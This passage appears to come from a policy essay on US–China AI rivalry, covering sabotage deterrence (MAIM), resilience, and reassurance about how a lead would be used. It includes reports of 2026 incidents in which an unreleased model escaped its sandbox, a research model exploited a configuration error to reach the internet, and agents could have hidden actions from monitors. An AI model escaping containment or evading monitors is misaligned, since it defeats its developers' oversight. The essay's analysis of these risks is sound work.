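In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack showed that a government at war may treat commercial data centers as targets. It was not a preventive attack in Burdette and Demelash's sense, because the war was not about a future AI system.

War also lowers C, because much of C in peacetime is the risk of starting a war. If C fell from 25 to 5, an attack with q at 0.2 would become worthwhile. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its economy or put pressure on its leaders. A program resilient enough to discourage an attack in peacetime could therefore still become a target in a war that began for other reasons.

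American discussion of a real preventive attack has also become more open. In its report of 27 August 2026, CNAS recommended that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The possible interventions included military strikes on the data centers that train or run a Chinese system, perhaps before the system was complete. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, calls this a proposal for strikes and notes that no attack has taken place.

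The entry's title makes the recommendation sound more definite than it does in CNAS's own summary, where CNAS recommends an exercise and diplomatic channels with China. CNAS is not part of the government, so its report is not an official threat, but a Chinese planner might still treat it as evidence of what Washington could consider. The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

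### Two plans based on resilience

Mazarr's plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also gather better intelligence on the other's program and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, for both the AI program and society as a whole. This would include dispersed and well-defended data centers, much stronger cybersecurity, and preparations to keep essential services running after an attack.

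Mazarr compares this resilience to the secure second strike, and wants each country to keep many different ways to retaliate. That could discourage a country from using advanced AI to attack. It would not help against a country that used AI to become far richer and more influential without attacking anyone, because there would be no attack to retaliate against. Mazarr relies on continued investment in AI to deal with that problem. But if both countries follow this advice, each may take the other's investment as a sign that it is racing.

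*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, when "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it before retaliating. The strategy mainly calls for making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever path AI takes and keep its options open, not to win the race or slow it down.

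Better defenses against a rival's AI lower L, the amount the United States would lose if the rival succeeded, so the country would have less to fear and less reason to attack. Such defenses may do more to avert an American preventive attack than anything China could do to protect its data centers. If they reduced L from 100 to 40, an attack with a 60 percent chance of success would have an expected benefit of 24, so it would no longer be worthwhile with C at 25.

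Schelling's argument about padlocks applies here. A leading country that wants to be safe from preventive attack may benefit when its rivals can protect themselves against its AI. It could, for example, tell them about flaws its models find in widely used software. But Mueller points out that sharing technology can also make a rival better at attacking.

Resilience is also expensive, because a government or company has to pay in advance for spare facilities and stricter security. These measures may slow the program down, and a country that expects to gain more by finishing first will be less willing to accept the delay. Securing the data centers alone may achieve little, because an attacker can instead target unprotected power lines, chip factories or researchers.

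Mueller still thinks resilience is one of the better options because most of the measures do not threaten anybody. A spare power supply does not help its owner attack China, whereas a new missile might. But Hendrycks and colleagues would like a country to reassure its rivals that they could stop its program if necessary, and it cannot do that while protecting the program as fully as possible.

### What would a rival do instead?

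A rival that decides against attacking a program can still race it. Suppose the rival can spend 30 on its own program for an even chance of avoiding L. Racing then has an expected cost of 80. When q is 0.6, attacking has an expected cost of 65, so the rival attacks. If resilience lowers q to 0.2, the expected cost of attacking rises to 105, and the rival races instead. Resilience has then prevented the attack but made the two countries compete harder.

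The rival might also try to deprive the program of chips. Even a program that could survive an attack on its present data centers would need new chips to grow. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 graphics processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and experts estimate that the number could rise to millions by 2030. CSIS argues that the real aim of American export controls on chips is to limit China's access to advanced AI. Export controls are much safer than bombing, though Vaynman and Volpe doubt that they will do enough to prevent rough technological parity.

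China cannot use the same method against the United States as easily. It could threaten the factories in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but an attack there might start a war far larger than one over a few data centers. Cutting off a state's supplies can also give it a reason to attack before it weakens. After the United States stopped selling oil to Japan in 1941, Japan's reserves shrank every month, and its leaders had a reason to fight before the oil ran out. Mueller cites Japan's decision as an example of desperation leading a state into a disastrous war.

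A rival that could not stop the program by force could still coerce its owner. It could threaten trade sanctions, military pressure on an ally or cyberattacks on other infrastructure unless the owner accepted limits on AI. Making the data centers safer would offer little protection against these threats. But an owner that expected to have AGI within a year might hold out until then.

Theft may be more attractive than any of these. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work. Some forms of resilience would make theft easier, because every spare copy of a model's weights is another that a spy could steal. But a rival that succeeded in stealing the technology would have less reason to attack.

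Two sides can be tempted to race even if both think racing is dangerous. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a situation in which Washington and Beijing both know that AI could be catastrophic, but each fears the other's success even more. Both would suffer in a catastrophe, while only the winner would gain supremacy. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from a game theory problem in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither competed.

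The incentives may change if both sides take the shared dangers more seriously. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and later adds risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and the loss of human control. He finds that these risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of the technology. An unstoppable program might help them cooperate by making sabotage less tempting, but its owner would also have less to fear from refusing to cooperate.

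## Would a visibly unstoppable AI program remove restraint?

If no rival can stop a country's AI program, the country has one less reason to hold back. It could hold back by developing AI more slowly than it is able to, for example to test one model before training the next, or by not using a lead in AI to overpower other countries. A rival can also hold back, by not attacking the program and not racing to match it.

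A country might build AI as fast as possible but use it mostly for medicine, or build it slowly and use it to topple a foreign government. Protecting a program could therefore strengthen restraint in how fast a country builds AI while weakening restraint in how it uses it, or the reverse.

### The case for leaving programs exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger of sabotage can restrain the pace of AI development. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate through AI because it would expect rivals to wreck the attempt.

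Delaney restates the argument as three claims, with the United States in the lead and China behind:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
2. China would therefore sabotage the American program.
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that cyberattacks and physical attacks are both feasible. The largest data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

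Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, but they think governments should make it more stable. They want states to tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable and agree on a ladder of responses, so that a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning. They also want inspections, and they advise against hardening data centers. They compare this advice to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves mostly undefended against each other's missiles.

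### How MAIM reverses the nuclear argument

Schelling wanted to protect the weapons a country would use to retaliate, whereas under MAIM the project a country might use to try to dominate others stays exposed. The two ideas share a principle, since Schelling also thought weapons that could disarm an enemy were dangerous. But a missile submarine has one main purpose, while the data centers that might produce a superintelligence also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary customers.

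Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, and accept that it does not work by retaliation. By Levy's distinction, MAIM is prevention rather than preemption, because the saboteur fears what the rival will be able to do later.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the nuclear kind of restraint may be missing from an AI race. In the model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

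(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of the attack, π is the chance of disarming the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 5 and D is 100, success has to be worth more than 110 when π is 0.5, and more than 950 when π is 0.1. A secure second strike makes π very small, and a country that waits is safe.

In the model's AI race, a country that waits is not safe, because the winner may dominate it or may lose control of its AI and ruin both countries. The model's assumption that the winner gains complete domination is doubtful, but the model does show why a country might race unless something deters it. MAIM is supposed to deter racing through the threat of sabotage.

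Exposed AI programs could also create an incentive to strike first, as bombers on open runways did. If two countries relied on their AI programs for their best cyber weapons, the first to sabotage the other's program could win the AI race and also weaken its rival's response. The danger would be smaller if each country kept means of sabotage that did not depend on its AI program, such as conventional missiles.

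### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that AI lacks features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They list seven such features and think AI development lacks four of them: a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, and both sides understand what will follow. They are unsure about the other three: the means of retaliation survive, retaliation succeeds, and the weapons stay under human control.

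Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions matter only for retaliation. A saboteur acts before the project is finished, so it doesn't need forces that could survive an attack and strike back. A developer that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers the objection about attribution, but the saboteur still has to know when to act.

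Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help and design their own successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could act. A company could also approach the line gradually, by giving AI a slightly larger share of its research each month. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research.

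Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while AI might take over the last tenth of a company's research without anyone outside the company noticing.

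A rival therefore needs a good view of the program. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold treats this as the central difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. Espionage could provide a first look, and Delaney expects American security to be weak enough for China to follow technical progress. But a rival would find it harder to predict what a model's owner will be able to do with it than to see what the model can do now.

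It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. According to MIRI, the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's programs but only slowed them down.

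The threat of sabotage may have to be very strong to stop a determined country. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a country and trying costs 20. The country should give up only if sabotage has more than an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If giving up would also let a rival win, a loss of 50, the figure rises to about 87 percent. A threat to damage other targets as well could work even if sabotage were less likely to stop the program. If going ahead would bring another 40 in damage to power grids and factories, a 40 percent chance of stopping the program would be enough in the first example. MIRI expects MAIM to drift toward such broad punishment, which could more easily lead to war.

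Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without stopping every program. An owner that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may avoid the most alarming methods. They add that if the owner hardens its data centers and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will have good evidence that it is belligerent. But an owner may also harden its data centers against thieves, or against its own models.

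Delaney's personal estimates for his three claims are 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the previous ones hold. He considers each step more likely than not, but multiplying the estimates gives only about a 25 percent chance that this sort of pressure slows AI development by at least six months.

### Does fear of sabotage slow anyone now?

If MAIM is already the default, some developers should be holding back because they fear attack. MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody could see threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 offer a partial test of this prediction, because OpenAI is a leading developer and explained why it slowed down.

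In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

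OpenAI's explanations concerned the behavior of its own models, not foreign attacks. But a company might not disclose that it fears sabotage, and a foreign government would probably address any threat to the US government rather than to the company. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the strongest threats only once a recursion begins. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that MAIM does not describe 2026 than that it will fail as a forecast.

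They also show the limits of restraint prompted by safety incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found, so a short pause may have been reasonable. But companies have strong reasons to hurry, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that most leading ones plan to automate AI research. The law may be slowing China more than the American companies. Export controls limit China's supply of chips, while OpenAI presented the pauses as its own decisions.

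OpenAI's repairs may also have made its program harder to sabotage. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and several layers of isolation meant to contain models. Some of these measures could also block foreign hackers. A suspicious government might then mistake ordinary safety work for the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as a sign of belligerence.

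Monitoring AI agents is difficult even for their developer. The Straits Times reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. A foreign government trying to judge whether a recursion had begun would be able to see much less than the developer.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI incidents but have said little publicly about the pace of development. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the plan. Under it, each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and they would share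 ways to test models and keep humans in control.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But the public plans include no promise to slow AI development or limit how either country uses a lead.

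### Promises about how a country will use its lead

MAIM tries to prevent a country from gaining a decisive lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) instead ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling." This reassurance does not require data centers to be vulnerable, so a country could combine it with resilience. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium similarly combines resilience with promises not to attack.

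A bare promise is easy to make and break, so Patell and Guest look first at costly signals, which are actions that would hurt an aggressive government if it imitated them or went back on them. Breaking a public promise, for example, may damage a government's reputation. But if an aggressive government gains 100 from trampling a rival and loses 30 from breaking its promise, it will break the promise. In their basic model, it keeps the promise only if the loss is at least as large as the gain.

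Spending money in advance does not solve this. Both a peaceful government and an aggressive one that expects to gain 100 later would pay 30 now to avoid a preventive war, so the rival could not tell from the payment which kind it faced.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why even an honest signal may not reassure. The first, the power-shift problem, is that a cost restraining the United States today may mean little after AI has made it far richer and less dependent on other countries. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. If each new administration independently had a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, the chance of at least one aggressive administration in four terms would be about 34 percent.

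A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word could work better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gain from attacking, which could be enormous. A powerful United States might also take the chips back by force, but if the host could destroy them immediately, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at once.

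The strongest reassurance would be a "foreclosure guarantee," which removes the option of trampling. The United States might build AI that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to help use them against other countries. Patell and Guest see serious difficulties with both. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check every known system and rule out secret ones. An AI system without dangerous abilities might still make scientific discoveries that lead to weapons, or help build a successor without such limits.

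Weapons could also have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields," which could fire only after an attack had begun. Their owner might try to fake an attack to trigger them, and an enemy might try to hide a real one. A rule that disables a weapon outside a certain area would be simpler, because the weapon would only have to determine its own location. Either way, a rival would want proof that the United States had no large arsenal without such limits.

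Some weaker measures could start sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. That requirement would need to be worded to cover AI-enabled attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week.

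Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is already uncertain. With the earlier figures (a feared loss L of 100, an attack that costs 25 and a chance of success q of 0.6), attacking is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the chance of being trampled is above about 42 percent. Suppose the rival is 80 percent sure that a decisive advantage is possible, 80 percent sure that the United States will get it, and 90 percent sure that the United States would use it to trample the rival. The combined chance is about 58 percent, so the rival attacks. If American commitments lower that last estimate to 60 percent, the combined chance falls to about 38 percent and the rival waits.

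The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the commitments only have to last until then. But if the rival is nearly certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it for trampling, Patell and Guest doubt that any measures available now would fully reassure the rival.

### Would a secure nuclear deterrent reassure a rival more?

A rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons does not have to rely on an American promise. Its deterrent could protect it from a future American government with different intentions, which helps with the type-shift problem. The deterrent also helps with the power-shift problem, as long as AI does not make it ineffective.

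Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and that dozens of warheads might survive. He also points out that a country with a decisive advantage may be unable to use it without heavy losses. The United States might be almost certain to win a confrontation with China and still avoid one in which it could lose several cities.

A secure nuclear deterrent can reassure a rival more than an American promise does. Suppose the rival fears a loss of 100, of which 70 comes from conquest or the overthrow of its government and 30 from economic decline. If it is 90 percent confident that its nuclear forces will prevent conquest and overthrow, its expected loss falls to 7 + 30 = 37. With q at 0.6, attacking the AI program then has an expected benefit of about 22, less than the cost of 25. If the rival has only an American promise and thinks the United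 States is as likely to break it as keep it, its expected loss is 35 + 30 = 65, and the expected benefit of attacking is 39, more than the cost.

But small doubts can reverse this result. If the rival's confidence in its nuclear forces falls from 90 to 80 percent, its expected loss rises to 44 and the attack is worth about 26, so the rival again expects to gain from attacking. Advances in AI could create such doubts even if the forces are still secure.

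A weakness in a nuclear force could take too long to repair. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a new class of American missile submarine. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, it might also find ways to exploit that weakness before the Navy could replace the boats. A rival with fewer submarines would have the same problem.

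The United States could help by limiting missile defenses and not deploying new systems for tracking a rival's submarines. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. But such limits are also promises that a future government could drop. The rival may rely more on its own measures, such as building quieter submarines or protecting its command networks.

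Nuclear weapons are also poor protection against smaller harms. A rival would hardly start a nuclear war because American companies had taken its export markets or AI-written propaganda had weakened its government. The stability-instability paradox suggests that confidence in the nuclear balance could even encourage such pressure. A secure deterrent would mainly reassure a rival that it would survive, so the rival could still have good reason to race on AI.

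### Resilience with and without limits

Resilience lowers q, and credible limits on use lower L. In the earlier example, the rival loses 25 by attacking, and it can spend 30 on its own program for an even chance of avoiding L. If limits halve L, the rival has these choices:

| The program | L | Net benefit of attacking | Net benefit of racing | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, no limits on use (q = 0.6) | 100 | 35 | 20 | Attack |
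| Resilient, no limits on use (q = 0.2) | 100 | −5 | 20 | Race |
| Exposed, credible limits (q = 0.6) | 50 | 5 | −5 | Attack |
| Resilient, credible limits (q = 0.2) | 50 | −15 | −5 | Neither |

With these numbers, neither resilience nor limits are enough alone, but together they remove the rival's reasons to attack and to race. The results depend on these numbers. If racing cost only 20, for example, the rival would race even in the last case.

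It also matters whether the rival's own program is resilient. The next table compares the likely effects on each kind of restraint.

| Case | Owner's pace | Owner's use of a lead | Rival's racing and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program resilient, no credible limits | Less reason to slow down | Weakest restraint, resting on domestic politics and the rival's nuclear forces | Fewer attacks once the protection works, but more racing and theft |
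| One program resilient, credible limits | Still free to hurry | Stronger restraint while the limits hold | Less reason to attack, some reason to catch up |
| Both resilient, no credible limits | Both hurry | Some restraint if neither gets far ahead | Little sabotage, hard racing |
| Both resilient, credible limits | Both can better afford to slow down | Strongest restraint | Least reason to attack, and less reason to race |

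The effect on attacks is the most certain, because a government gains little from an attack it expects to fail. Even this effect applies mainly to large peacetime attacks once the protection is in place.

It is harder to predict how two resilient programs would affect the use of a lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was then about six months behind the United States, a small gap if progress stayed gradual. But if AI could do ten years of research in one, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. If both programs were resilient, one country might then be far ahead, with the other unable to stop it.

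The two cases with credible limits are the most uncertain, because no country has made such limits on advanced AI believable to a rival. Even a small success in convincing a rival could matter if it was already unsure of the threat. But nobody knows how much evidence Chinese or American leaders would want.

The effect on the owner's pace is the hardest to predict. Ending the threat of sabotage would remove one reason to slow down, but that reason seems to have had little effect so far. Limits on use would make it less dangerous to finish second, so two governments might accept a slower pace. They would still need a separate agreement to slow down, because a company can keep every promise about foreign countries and still train its next model as fast as it can.
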